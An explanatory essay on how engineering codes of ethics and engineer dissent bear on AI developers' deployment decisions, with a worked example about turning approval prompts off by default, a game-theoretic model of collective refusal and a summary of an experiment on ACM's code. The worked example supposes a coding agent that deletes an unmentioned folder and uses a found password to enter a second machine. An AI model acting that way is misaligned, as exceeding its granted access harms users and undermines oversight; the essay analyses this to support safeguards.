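# Professional codes of ethics and engineer dissent as constraints on what AI developers deploy

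## What engineers' codes say about releasing an unsafe system

In a code of ethics, a professional society sets out the duties its members owe to the public, employers, clients and colleagues. Engineering societies in the United States have published such codes since the first half of the twentieth century. Most of the codes include, at or near the top, a rule that engineers must put the safety, health and welfare of the public above their other duties, including loyalty to their employer. This rule can be called the "paramount clause," after the words "hold paramount" in several of the codes.

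Some of the engineers and computer scientists at companies that develop AI belong to professional societies with codes of ethics. Whether a code, or an engineer who objects in its spirit, can change what a developer releases depends on what the code asks for, and also on outside factors such as the law and the temper of managers. Five codes matter most for AI. One belongs to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States. Another belongs to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which covers electrical engineering and neighbouring fields. A third belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery, ACM (2018), a society for computing professionals. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adapted ACM's code for "AI professionals" and adopted the result in January 2019. ACM and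 the IEEE Computer Society jointly wrote the oldest of the five, the Software Engineering Code of 1999.

### What a deployment decision settles

An AI agent is a program in which a model works through a task by repeatedly choosing its own next step, such as reading a file, running a command, searching the web or sending a message, and taking in the result. A deployment decision is a developer's decision to put an AI system into use, inside or outside the company, with a given set of permissions and safeguards. For an agent, this usually involves more than whether to release it. The developer also has to decide which tools the agent gets and what it can do with them (for example, whether it can delete a customer's files or only read them), how long it may run, and when it must ask a person. It must also decide who monitors the agent, who can stop it, and whether customers can use it or only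 the developer's own staff.

Autonomy, in this setting, is how much a system may do without a person's approval: which tools it can use, for how long, and with what access. Oversight is the means by which people approve, watch, correct or stop what the system does. A developer can raise both at once, for instance by letting an agent work overnight while a team watches its logs. An approval prompt, the message in which an agent asks the user to allow an action before taking it, touches both. Without the prompt the agent may do more unasked, and a person loses a chance to stop it. (The word "autonomy" also occurs in ACM's code, but there it means the right of individuals to govern their own lives.)

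Dissent is any objection by an employee to an employer's decision. Voice is objecting while staying in the job, alone or with others, such as by commenting on a release ticket that the tests look bad or signing a letter with colleagues. Refusal is declining to do or approve a piece of work while staying in the job. Exit is resigning because of an objection. Whistleblowing is reporting a danger or wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command, to a regulator, the press or another body able to act. Retaliation is when an employer dismisses, demotes or otherwise harms an employee for objecting.

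### Codes for people, principles for companies, rules for models

A body outside the company writes a professional code, which places duties on individual people. AI developers publish two other kinds of document that could be mistaken for one. Company AI principles, such as Google's, are a firm's promises about its own conduct, and the firm can rewrite them. Rules for the model, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, describe how the AI system should behave, and the developer trains the system towards them. Such a rule might require an agent to ask before it deletes anything, but it places no duty on the engineer who ships the agent.

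A note at the end of NSPE's code explains that the code covers professional services, which only "real persons" can perform, and that real persons also set the policies of businesses. On that reading, the code binds a vice-president of engineering who belongs to the society, regardless of company policy, but not the corporation itself. ACM's code is also meant for students and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", though only members must commit to it. Schwartz (2017), then NSPE's general counsel, notes in *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics*, his survey of American codes, that some societies discipline members who break their codes, while others offer the codes only as guidance.

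### Public safety and the approval of work

NSPE's code twice requires engineers to hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public, as the first of its "fundamental canons" and again as the first rule of practice. IEEE members agree to do the same. This is a firmer commitment than the one in an older version of IEEE's *Code of Ethics*, in which members agreed "to accept responsibility in making engineering decisions consistent with" public safety. That wording made safety a condition on decisions but did not rank it above other conditions.

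The ACM and AAAI codes use a broader term, "the public good". They list principles, acknowledge that several may apply to one case with different weight, and ask professionals to decide with the understanding that "the public good is the paramount consideration". The public good includes privacy, fairness and the environment, so a release can go against it without putting anyone in physical danger. The matching rule in the Software Engineering Code, clause 1.02, has engineers "moderate" the interests of the employer, the client and the users with the public good. The drafters seem to have meant more than compromise by "moderate", since Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson's *Computer Society and ACM Approve Software Engineering Code of Ethics* calls the public's well-being the final arbiter in all decisions. They also moved the public to the front of the code by version 5.2 of the draft, where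 version 3.0 had begun with the product.

Clause 1.03 of the Software Engineering Code, as the IEEE Computer Society publishes it, comes closest to settling when an engineer should approve a release, which a priority among duties leaves open. Engineers may approve software "only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe", meets its specifications, passes appropriate tests, and does not diminish quality of life or privacy or harm the environment. All of these conditions apply, so an engineer who thinks a product is safe overall but has watched it fail an appropriate test may not approve it.

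NSPE has a stricter rule, but it covers only engineering documents. Members may approve only documents that conform to applicable standards, and may not complete, sign or seal plans or specifications that don't. If the employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. No other clause in the five codes goes as far, since this one combines refusal, whistleblowing and partial exit (from the project, though not from the job). The rule suits a bridge, which has drawings, a published standard and an engineer who seals the drawings, but a software release may have none of these.

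Clause 2.5 of ACM's code, which AAAI's code copies, calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and mitigating the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its risk should be reassessed frequently as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Clause 2.9, on security, adds that not implementing a system may be the best option when misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable. Under clause 2.6, a professional's own ethical judgment "should be the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment", which plainly supports refusal, although the clause's heading is about competence. IEEE's short code doesn't address approving or refusing work, except for a rule that members take on technological tasks only if they are qualified or have disclosed their limitations.

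### Reporting a danger

All five codes contain a duty to report danger, and here the differences in strength are more than a matter of "shall" against "should".

| Code | Verb | What triggers the duty | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | "shall" | Someone overrules the engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property | The employer or client, and "such other authority as may be appropriate" |
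| IEEE | members "agree" | Factors that might endanger the public or the environment | Unnamed |
| ACM and AAAI | "should", with "must" for major risks | Any signs of system risks that might result in harm | "Appropriate parties"; outsiders if leaders fail to act |
| Software Engineering Code | "shall, as appropriate" | Actual or potential danger that the engineer reasonably links to the software | "Appropriate persons or authorities" |

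NSPE uses the strongest verb but sets the narrowest conditions. Its clause II.1.a applies only when an engineer's judgment has been overruled and life or property is at stake. ACM's duty applies most broadly. Its verb is generally the weakest, though any issue that might result in major risk "must be reported". Only ACM and AAAI mention whistleblowing by name. ACM's clause 1.2 allows that it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing about a risk. The clause adds that capricious or misguided reporting can itself do harm, and it calls for a careful assessment first. Clause 1.04 of the Software Engineering Code covers dangers to the user as well as to the public, which matters for a product likely to harm its customers first.

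None of these clauses names a regulator. Schwartz counts the vagueness of "appropriate authorities" as a difficulty because an engineer who wants to comply cannot tell from the code where to report. He adds that, on the generally accepted view, an engineer who has reported to the appropriate authorities has met the obligation, even if they do nothing. The codes therefore require an engineer to report a danger but not to stop it. If a manager overrules her and the regulator she notifies does not respond, the product can be released while she remains in full compliance.

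### Duties to the employer

The codes that put the public first also give engineers duties to their employers. NSPE requires members to act for each employer or client "as faithful agents or trustees" and forbids them to reveal facts or data without the employer's consent, "except as authorized or required by law or this Code". A later clause, III.4, repeats the ban for confidential business and technical information but omits the exception. Read alone, III.4 would stop an engineer from showing unpublished test results to anyone outside the organization without consent.

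Schwartz resolves both conflicts in favour of the public. He writes that a "faithful agent" is open with the employer and acts for the employer's benefit, but must balance this with protecting public health and safety, and does not owe blind obedience. He also holds that an employer's confidentiality restrictions cannot stand in the way when the information concerns a danger to the public or a serious violation of law. He contrasts engineers with lawyers and physicians, who in his account owe their first duty to the client or patient. He concedes that the conflict can put the engineer in an "untenable position". His reading of the word "paramount" is sensible, but the text of III.4 does not contain it, so an engineer who relied on it would be relying on the society's lawyer.

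Clause 1.7 of the ACM code requires professionals to protect confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has violated the law, the organisation's regulations or the code, in which case they may disclose it only to appropriate authorities. Clause 2.3 requires them to follow their employer's rules and policies unless there is "a compelling ethical justification to do otherwise". They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels first, and must accept responsibility if they break it. The IEEE code avoids a conflict between duties by omitting any clause on loyalty to the employer. It also contains a promise "to not retaliate against individuals reporting a violation", which the other codes might usefully have included.

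### Revisions up to 2026

The American texts predate today's AI agents, and the societies have changed them little. NSPE (2026) traces its code from a suggested draft in 1935 through the canons of 1946 to the formal code of 1964. The latest amendment it records, from 2019, concerns dignity and non-discrimination. IEEE's code includes revisions through June 2020, and a new one would require three months' notice to members, a chance for IEEE's major boards to discuss it and a two-thirds vote of the directors present. AAAI kept ACM's clause numbers and its wording on risk, deployment and whistleblowing, except that it replaced "computing professional" with "AI professional". The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* page, which has a 2026 copyright notice, still shows the joint task force's 1999 text.

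The few recent developments concern engineers who use AI in their own work. NSPE's *PR PE Matters* (2025) announced five new cases from the society's Board of Ethical Review, which has applied the code to hypothetical situations since 1954. Their topics include the use of AI in engineering practice and the balance between a client's directives and the public welfare. In Britain, the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026) overhauled its code in April 2026 and added guidance on AI, covering how members should keep their integrity and accountability "when using such tools". This helps a structural engineer who drafts a report with a chatbot, but it offers little to the people who build chatbots.

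Two older changes to NSPE's code bear on dissent. The society once banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners on safety. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 and the society deleted the ban, so a society can't justify restraining competition through its code on safety grounds. Until 2001, the code also had a clause against strikes, so engineers who went on strike over a safety objection could have been violating their own code.

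### A worked example: approval prompts off by default

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that edits customers' programs and runs commands on their machines. The agent currently asks before it deletes files, installs software or contacts an outside server. Customers find the prompts tiresome, and a rival's agent has fewer of them. A product manager tells an engineer to write the change that turns the prompts off by default, and then to approve the release. In her tests, the agent went beyond its instructions in a few sessions out of every hundred. It deleted a folder that nobody had mentioned, and once it used a password it found in a file to get into a second machine. She thinks the prompts would have caught most of this. Suppose also that all five codes apply to her.

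Clause II.3.a of NSPE's code requires professional reports to include all relevant information, so the engineer must include the bad sessions in the release report even if her manager objects. She advises keeping the prompts on, and the manager overrules her. Clause II.1.a applies if that decision endangers life or property. Lost files and an intrusion look like danger to property, and perhaps to life if a hospital is among the customers. The manager will answer that customers keep backups and can turn the prompts back on. If the engineer is right about the danger, she must notify her employer, which presumably means somebody above the manager, and any other appropriate authority. For a bridge, that could be the local building department, but the code doesn't indicate who it would be for a coding agent's default setting. The clause requiring engineers to notify the authorities and withdraw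 probably doesn't apply, because a changed setting is hardly a plan or specification and there may be no applicable standard on approval prompts for it to violate. Once she has given notice, nothing in the code plainly forbids her to write the change, and her duty as a faithful agent is some reason to write it.

IEEE's code requires the engineer to speak up sooner. She must "disclose promptly" anything that might endanger the public, even if nobody has overruled her. She could argue that this includes telling customers. The code does not specify whom she should tell, whether she may approve the release, or what to do about confidential test results. If she reports a violation of the code and her manager is also an IEEE member, he has promised not to retaliate. That promise does not clearly cover an ordinary technical objection, which accuses nobody of a violation.

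The Software Engineering Code treats the manager's two instructions, to write the change and to approve the release, differently. Under clause 1.03, the engineer cannot approve the release, because she believes the agent is unsafe without the prompts, and an agent that uses a stray password to enter a second machine does not meet any reasonable specification. The qualifier "as appropriate" leaves only a little room when the tests are her own. But the clause does not forbid her to write software that she would decline to approve, so if the manager finds a colleague to approve the release, she can write the change without violating 1.03. Clause 1.04 still requires her to disclose the danger to appropriate persons or authorities.

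The engineer and the manager can both cite ACM's code, and AAAI's, in their favor. The engineer can cite clauses 1.2 (report signs of risk), 1.3 (disclose a system's limitations to the appropriate parties) and 2.6, which lets her turn down the assignment on her own ethical judgment. The manager can cite 2.9, which asks professionals to discourage security precautions that are "too confusing, are situationally inappropriate, or otherwise inhibit legitimate use". A prompt that users click through forty times a day fits that description fairly well. He can also take the first option in clause 2.5, ship the agent, and promise to reassess the risk every week. A fair reader would probably side with the engineer, because clause 2.5 also calls for extraordinary care in mitigating risks, and the manager is removing a mitigation without replacing it. If he offered a substitute, such as a sandbox (a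 closed-off environment in which the agent can damage only copies), the reader might side with him instead. The code would support releasing the agent with either safeguard, and the remaining dispute would be about whether the sandbox contains the agent.

Clause 1.7, on confidentiality, allows the engineer to take the test results to an appropriate authority only if they are evidence that someone broke a law, an internal rule or the code. If the company has a written policy that agents must ask before they delete anything, the release violates that policy and she may report the results. Her case is weaker without such a policy, because she would have to argue that the release breaches the code itself.

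None of the five codes specifies how many bad sessions in a hundred are too many, whether a safeguard may be off by default if the user can turn it on, or how closely someone must monitor the agent after release. They leave these questions to the engineer's judgment or to standards that do not yet exist. For systems that become part of the infrastructure of society, however, clause 3.7 of the ACM code gives professionals a duty to see that standards of care are developed where none exist.

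If the company instead gives the agent only to its own programmers, IEEE's disclosure clause fits less well, because it concerns danger to "the public or the environment" and a developer's staff are not clearly part of the public. NSPE's clause II.1.a still applies if property is in danger, apparently including the employer's. ACM's code applies most clearly, since its definition of harm includes the unjustified destruction of information, without specifying whose. If the agent can reach machines outside the company, as it did in the test with the password, danger to the public is relevant again under all five codes.

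## Arguments for and against putting public safety above the employer

The engineer whose manager wants the approval prompts off could know the codes and still ask why she should follow them. She needs the job, she never swore an oath, and the manager can probably find someone else to write the change. Michael Davis, an American philosopher who studies the professions, gave the best-known answer in a 1991 essay, which the Online Ethics Center republished as Davis (2009), *Thinking Like an Engineer*. He holds that engineers need a code to know how to act and to judge one another's conduct, and that nobody can understand engineering as a profession without it.

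### A code as an agreement among engineers

A teaching text, Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, sets the argument out at length. It describes a code as a "contract between professionals", meaning people who want to serve the same ideal and can serve it better if they cooperate. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Now and then an employer will ask an engineer for work that is profitable but puts other people at risk, perhaps including people she cares about.
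2. If engineers share no rule against such work, she can object only "personally". The employer can treat her qualms as a defect, much like a tendency to make errors, and replace her with an engineer who has none.
3. Under that pressure most engineers would keep quiet, and everyone, engineers included, would live with more dangerous products.
4. If most engineers refuse such work as part of being an engineer, an employer gains little by replacing one of them, and she can expect some help from the others.
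5. Every engineer benefits from this practice, both as a member of the public and as someone who less often has to choose between her conscience and her job.
6. An engineer who makes an exception for herself, because her job or the firm's future is at stake, relies on an excuse that she could not allow other engineers. Engineers have the code largely to rule that excuse out.

She should therefore follow the code even when it costs her something.

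The obligation doesn't depend on a promise. Luegenbiehl and Davis compare it to a "contract implied in law", which rests on what it is fair to require of someone who has benefited from her own action, here claiming to be an engineer. Davis adds in the encyclopedia entry *ethics and engineering* that the profession never accepts "I didn't promise to follow the code" as a defence. Job titles therefore matter more than one would like. Many people who build AI systems call themselves researchers or "members of technical staff", and some trained as physicists or mathematicians. It is not clear that someone who has never claimed to be an engineer, or benefited from the name, has entered the agreement.

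The argument also depends on engineers generally acting as the code requires. Luegenbiehl and Davis concede that otherwise the code would be a "dead letter" and an objector would have only her private judgment. Their evidence that engineers do act this way is thin because they cite a single case, in which engineers unanimously advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They add that engineers can follow the practice without knowing that the code exists. For an AI developer, the number of staff who would balk at the same release therefore matters more than the number who belong to ACM.

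### When to go public

Whistleblowing needs more justification than objecting inside the company, because it usually breaks a confidence and the whistleblower often loses her job. The teaching page *DeGeorge's Conditions* quotes a rule of thumb from Richard De George, a philosopher who wrote on business ethics. Under this rule, engineers may go public about a product's safety if the harm will be "serious and considerable", if they have told their superiors, and if they have exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board of directors. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

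The engineer in the approval-prompt example does not meet these conditions yet. She could fairly call the harm serious, because if customers run ten thousand sessions a day and three in a hundred go badly, that makes three hundred bad sessions a day, and one of them could be an intrusion into a hospital's network. She has told her manager, but not the board or anyone between him and the board, and a release planned for Friday may go out before the board meets. If the board hears her and turns her down, she may go public, but it is harder to say whether she must. Her logs would probably persuade an impartial reader, although they are confidential. Publicity is also more likely to work here than with most products, because the company can turn the prompts back on in an afternoon, whereas a carmaker would have to recall its cars.

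De George wrote about going public, which is only one form of whistleblowing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) distinguishes reports to a supervisory authority from reports to the public through the media, and finds that public reports raise the most ethical questions. NSPE's duty to notify the authorities applies even if an engineer has not yet gone to the board, so she could have to write to a regulator before De George's conditions would permit her to contact a newspaper.

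Davis later proposed a rival account. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes his suggestion that the obligation derives "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". On his view, an employee must speak out if she learned what she knows through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she reveals it. She must also believe, with good reason, that the last two conditions hold. Davis thought that De George's conditions fit real whistleblowers badly, since most of them suffer heavily for it, many fail to prevent the harm, and some have no harm left to prevent. For example, Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had opposed the Challenger launch, testified to the presidential commission when it was too late to save anyone. Defenders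 of the older view reply that Davis misread both that view and the cases.

In the case of the approval prompts, different people have duties under the two accounts. If the engineer wrote the change, she is implicated on Davis's account, but a colleague in billing who saw the test results is not, even if the colleague knows a journalist and would be more likely to succeed. The company may be guilty only of a poor product decision if its release notes explain that the prompts are off and describe what happened in the tests. If it hides the results from customers, the wrong is much clearer, and the engineer would have to speak even if she expected nobody to listen. Refusing to write the change, or resigning, might not end her complicity, because the agent would still contain her earlier work.

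The accounts also differ after an accident. Suppose the agent destroys a customer's records, and the company quietly restores the prompts and blames the customer. De George's conditions impose no duty on the engineer to disclose this, because publicity would no longer prevent the harm. Davis's conditions would impose one if her silence helped the company deceive the customer. De George's account is more useful for predicting whether a disclosure will change a release, because it makes the duty depend on whether publicity will work. But it excuses engineers who expect to fail, as most will in a company that ignores objections.

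### How far AI development resembles medicine

Doctors are officially expected to put the patient before the hospital's budget, and several writers on AI ethics have taken medicine as their model. But Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that AI development lacks four things that make medical ethics work: common aims, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and accountability. He was writing about statements of principle, which at least 84 initiatives had produced by then, but most of his argument also applies to professional codes.

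A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get well, but an AI developer, its customers and the people its product affects may want quite different things. Mittelstadt concludes that ethical decisions therefore turn into a competition between interests. The same is true at a company that builds chemical plants. Engineering codes make public safety paramount because the interests of employers and the public diverge. The lack of a common aim therefore doesn't make a code pointless for AI developers, but it does mean they will face more pressure to ignore one.

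AI's lack of a professional history is a more serious problem for Davis's argument. Medicine revised its norms after specific failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses that included the Tuskegee syphilis study. Mittelstadt finds nothing comparable in AI, where developers come from many disciplines and often never see the people their decisions harm. Without settled norms, an engineer who refuses has little reason to expect her colleagues to refuse as well, and Davis's argument depends on that expectation. Engineers did build such norms, but it took them 65 years, and AI developers are unlikely to have that long. The 1912 code of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, which Luegenbiehl and Davis reprint, told members to treat the protection of a client's or employer's interests as their first professional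 obligation. By 1977 the engineering societies' joint code required members to hold public safety paramount.

Mittelstadt argues that a principle doesn't settle what to do in a particular case. Hospitals have review committees, medical boards and precedents to help them decide, while AI developers interpret vague terms as they see fit. Engineers have at least a small stock of precedents, since NSPE's ethics board had published about 200 opinions in collected volumes by the time Luegenbiehl and Davis wrote. A professional society for AI could publish similar opinions about agents, but its members would have to be willing to submit real cases, which their employers would probably regard as confidential.

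The codes are weakest on accountability. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise, whereas ACM or IEEE can at most expel a member, who can go on working as before. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) also considers the loss of membership a weak threat, and only two of the 21 major sets of AI guidelines compared there discussed protection for whistleblowers. Luegenbiehl and Davis say that engineering societies generally don't enforce their codes, and that an engineer who breaks one risks little besides the bad opinion of those who know what she did. Their argument relies on colleagues rather than punishment, so a manager who doubts that the colleagues will hold firm has nothing else to fear from the code.

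Mittelstadt still sees a role for professions and suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with systems built for the public sector. He also wants attention to move from individuals to organisations, because "developers will always be constrained by the institutions that employ them".

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

One argument against putting public safety above the employer is that nobody elected engineers to decide which risks are acceptable. An engineer who blocks a release because she finds the risk too high imposes her view on customers who might gladly accept that risk for a faster agent. Even supporters of strong codes worry about this. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) argues that AI development should become a profession, but that developers should not be at the centre of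 decisions about what is ethical. It says everyone with a stake should agree on those decisions. Since no procedure for reaching such an agreement exists, developers end up as "judge and jury" without any training for the role.

Managers have no mandate from the public either, so the objection that engineers lack one can't show that managers should decide. The objection is also weaker against some kinds of dissent than others. An engineer who reports a danger to a regulator informs people who do have a mandate and leaves the decision to them. An engineer who declines to write a change withdraws only her own work, and the company may still ship. The objection is most serious when engineers have sign-off authority, or when a professional convention is so strong that no qualified person will do the job, because technical staff can then veto a product that the law allows. A company or legislature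 could limit the veto by tying it to published conditions, such as a failed test, and by letting someone overrule it on the record, but these limits would also make the veto easier for managers to get around.

It can also be unclear what putting safety first requires. Luegenbiehl and Davis consider what "public" means and find that the obvious readings fail. If it means everyone more or less equally, a danger that falls only on children is not a danger to the public, and the duty is too weak. If it means anyone at all, engineers could never build an aeroplane, since aeroplanes put somebody at risk. Davis counts as the public those people who lack the information, technical knowledge or time to protect themselves from what engineers do. By that test the Challenger's crew belonged to the public, because they had not heard about the fault in the boosters. The test also helps when a company gives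 the agent only to its own programmers. Staff who have read the test report can more or less protect themselves, but those who unexpectedly find the agent on their machines with the prompts off are members of the public, even though they work for the developer.

The "paramount" clause is harder to apply when competent people disagree about the risk itself. One engineer may think that a sandbox will contain an agent while another thinks the agent will escape, and both can sincerely claim to put the public first. The textbook *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* accepts that engineers will disagree about what "paramount" requires, but says that all of them must put the public's welfare before personal or business concerns in their reasoning. On this reading, the clause rules out some reasons for shipping but doesn't settle which engineer is right. An engineer may argue for shipping because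 the sandbox held in two hundred attempts, but not because a rival ships next week. People can still present a business reason as a safety reason, and this is easier when less is known about the system's behaviour. A rule about who must prove what would help more than a ranking of values. Clause 1.03 of the Software Engineering Code is such a rule, because it requires engineers to have a "well-founded belief" that software is safe before they approve it. If experts are evenly split on whether the agent is safe, that belief is hard to claim, and the engineer should not approve the agent.

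### If she refuses, someone else will do it

Most managers would argue on practical grounds that the engineer would lose her job by refusing and the public would be no safer. If she won't write the change, a colleague will, and he may be less careful. She might have insisted on a log of every deleted file or a warning in the settings menu, and he won't think of either. If the whole team refuses, a rival company will sell the customers an agent with no prompts.

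On Davis's account of complicity, she should not contribute to a serious wrong even if someone else will. That may be right as a matter of conscience, but it doesn't help the customers. A more practical answer is that replacing her takes time. Her replacement has to learn the system, and someone will ask why she refused, so even a failed refusal can delay a release or bring more people into the argument. She may also do more good by staying and bargaining for the sandbox. The objection that someone else will do the work is sometimes correct, particularly when her own concerns are already widely known and the work, such as turning off a prompt, is easy and many people can do it.

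Strümke and colleagues treat the threat of replacement as the main reason ethical guidelines have changed so little in AI. They define a social dilemma as a situation in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but the drawbacks for individuals are large enough that they refrain. Society wants ethical development, and the company wants profit and survival in its market. The developer wants ethical development too, as a member of society, but wants above all to keep her job. In their example, a hiring tool turns out to discriminate against minorities, and fixing it would lower its performance. The developers tell management, which dismisses the concern or threatens to replace them. Strümke and colleagues say they generalised this from many conversations with developers who approached them at conferences, which makes the problem believable but doesn't show how common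 it is. They also point out that adding an ethicist to the team changes little, because the ethicist is also an employee.

Strümke and colleagues see the same dilemma among companies. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so it has the same reason to go along as its developers do. They expect that solving the dilemma for developers would also solve it for companies, since a company that cannot find developers for unethical work cannot do the work. They propose a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- and high-risk systems, with national registers of developers, a single code, and loss of the licence for serious breaches. An employer would then know that any replacement follows the same rules. Strümke and colleagues admit that nobody can test such a policy in a controlled way and that codes may matter less than they believe. Their reasoning about companies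 also has a gap, because a licence in one country does not bind developers in another. Licensing would have to cover every country with a serious competitor.

### A game with twenty engineers

A simple example shows how much depends on who can stop a release. Suppose 20 engineers work on a product, and all of them know the planned release is bad. An engineer who refuses to work on it loses 100 in pay and prospects, whether or not the release is stopped. Stopping it is worth 300 to each engineer, including those who did not refuse. The two amounts are invented, and only their ratio matters.

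Assume first that the company can ship unless all 20 refuse. An engineer who goes along gets 0, because the product ships. If she refuses, she pays 100 and gains 300 only if the other 19 refuse too. Writing *p* for the chance of that, refusing pays if

300*p* − 100 > 0, that is, if *p* > 1/3.

If each of the others refuses independently with the same probability *q*, the chance that all 19 refuse is *p* = *q*¹⁹, and *q* must be above about 0.94 for refusing to be worthwhile. In a team where everyone is 90% likely to refuse, *p* is only 13.5%, and an engineer who refuses loses about 60 on average. Yet if all 20 refuse, each ends up with 200, and nobody would gain by being the only one not to refuse. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody refuses and one in which nobody does.

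Davis's convention is a way to get from the bad outcome to the good one. The game suggests that even strong consciences are not enough if engineers decide separately. If 19 engineers each have a 40% chance of refusing and decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is about one in 36 million. If they instead all look to the same rule, and there is a 40% chance that it leads the whole team to refuse, then *p* is 40% and refusing is the better choice. On these numbers, a code helps mainly by making engineers act together, and only a little by making each of them more scrupulous.

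Other rules for stopping the release give different results, again assuming that the others decide independently with equal probability:

| What stops the release | When one engineer's refusal makes the difference | When refusing pays |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 refuse | The other 19 all refuse | Each of the others is more than about 94% likely to refuse |
| Any 10 refuse | Exactly 9 of the others refuse | Never, since the chance of this is at most about 18% |
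| Any 1 refuses | None of the others refuses | Each of the others is less than about 6% likely to refuse |
| One irreplaceable engineer with sign-off authority refuses | Always | Always, with a gain of 200 |

When ten refusals are enough, as in the second row, an engineer can hope that ten others will refuse and spare her the burden. So although ten refusals are easier to get than twenty, a shared expectation is no longer enough, and the convention has to rely on Davis's sixth premise, that it is unfair to take the benefit and leave the burden to others. Only some engineers will find that persuasive.

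An engineer with sign-off authority does not have to guess what her colleagues will do, but her position depends on whether the company can replace her. If it can dismiss her and appoint someone who will sign, refusing is worthwhile only while the chance of that stays below two thirds. A rule that protects her from being replaced therefore matters about as much as the authority itself.

When everyone must refuse, protecting engineers from the consequences helps less than one might expect. If legal protection reduced what an engineer loses by refusing from 100 to 10, each of the others would still have to be about 84% likely to refuse. Doubt about the risk raises the required likelihood. Suppose the loss is still 100, but the engineers see only an even chance that the release is bad and gain nothing by stopping a good one. Stopping the release is then worth 150 on average, so *p* must exceed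 two thirds and *q* must be about 98%. Disagreement among experts can therefore prevent a collective refusal even if everyone agrees that safety comes first.

The model leaves out much of what happens in an office. Engineers talk before they decide, and they can sign a pledge that takes effect only if all the others sign, so that nobody suffers for a refusal that fails. Managers may give in after three refusals, punish whoever started it, or move the work to another team. Some engineers have savings and outside offers, while others have a visa tied to the job, so refusing would hurt some of the 20 more than others. The game includes only each engineer's own gains, though many would refuse for the sake of strangers, and it has no regulator or journalist she could go to. It also has only one company. If a rival already sells the same customers an agent without prompts, stopping this release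 may be worth far less than 300, and if it is worth less than 100, even an irreplaceable engineer with sign-off authority loses by refusing.

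## Experiments and surveys of software engineers

Davis's argument works only if engineers generally do what their code requires, and Luegenbiehl and Davis could cite just one case of engineers doing so. Researchers can get better evidence by showing a code to some engineers but not others and comparing their decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) did this with ACM's code in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* and found no significant difference.

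### An experiment with ACM's code

McNamara and colleagues recruited 63 undergraduates from a third-year software engineering course in exchange for extra credit, and paid a research firm $4,000 to find 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Participants read about a fictional company they had just joined as lead developer. A randomly chosen 29 students and 49 professionals learned that the company's culture was based on ACM's code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The other 34 students and 56 professionals learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 vignettes, each describing a dilemma, and picked one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

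Seven of the vignettes came from a programmers' forum and four from an earlier study of company codes. One resembles the dispute between Waymo and Uber, in which an engineer took Waymo's self-driving code home before leaving for a competitor. In it, the participant can download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office. In another, which resembles the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the participant can write software that evades a test. Others concern the collection of user data, honesty with customers and the responsibility to report a problem.

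The table shows how many people in each group chose one of the answers. In the first two rows, it counts the worse answer (taking the data home or writing the test-evading software). In the other two, it counts the answer listed first.

| Vignette | Professionals with the code | Professionals without it | Students with the code | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data at home (Waymo) | 10% | 11% | 0% | 3% |
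| Evading a test (Volkswagen) | 43% | 38% | 17% | 21% |
| Responsibility to report | 71% | 59% | 79% | 68% |
| Intellectual property | 71% | 50% | 45% | 47% |

Nearly everyone chose to stay late in the Waymo vignette, with or without the code of ethics, so the code could hardly have improved the responses. There was much more room for improvement in the Volkswagen vignette, where, by the published counts, 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write the software, and those who had seen the code of ethics were slightly more willing than those who had not.

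For each vignette, McNamara and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and checks whether the ranks differ between groups by more than chance would explain. Eleven such tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 43% chance of producing at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. They therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, under which a single low p-value must be about 0.0045 or less, instead of 0.05, to count as significant. No vignette showed a significant difference between groups, among students or professionals. Excluding two students who had barely looked at the code of ethics did not change this result.

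The correction matters for the vignette on intellectual property. A simple comparison of the two proportions among professionals gives a p-value of about 0.025, which would count as significant if this were the only vignette. The students show no such gap, so chance is the more likely explanation.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

McNamara and colleagues say that more participants might have produced significant results, and some arithmetic shows how many developers the code would have had to sway. Suppose half of the professionals without the code choose the better answer. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then about

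√(0.25/49 + 0.25/56) ≈ 0.098.

Among professionals, a real difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 27 percentage points, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% threshold. Among students, whose groups were smaller, it must be about 35 points. If the code affects answers to only one vignette, the corrected threshold raises the figure for professionals to about 36 points.

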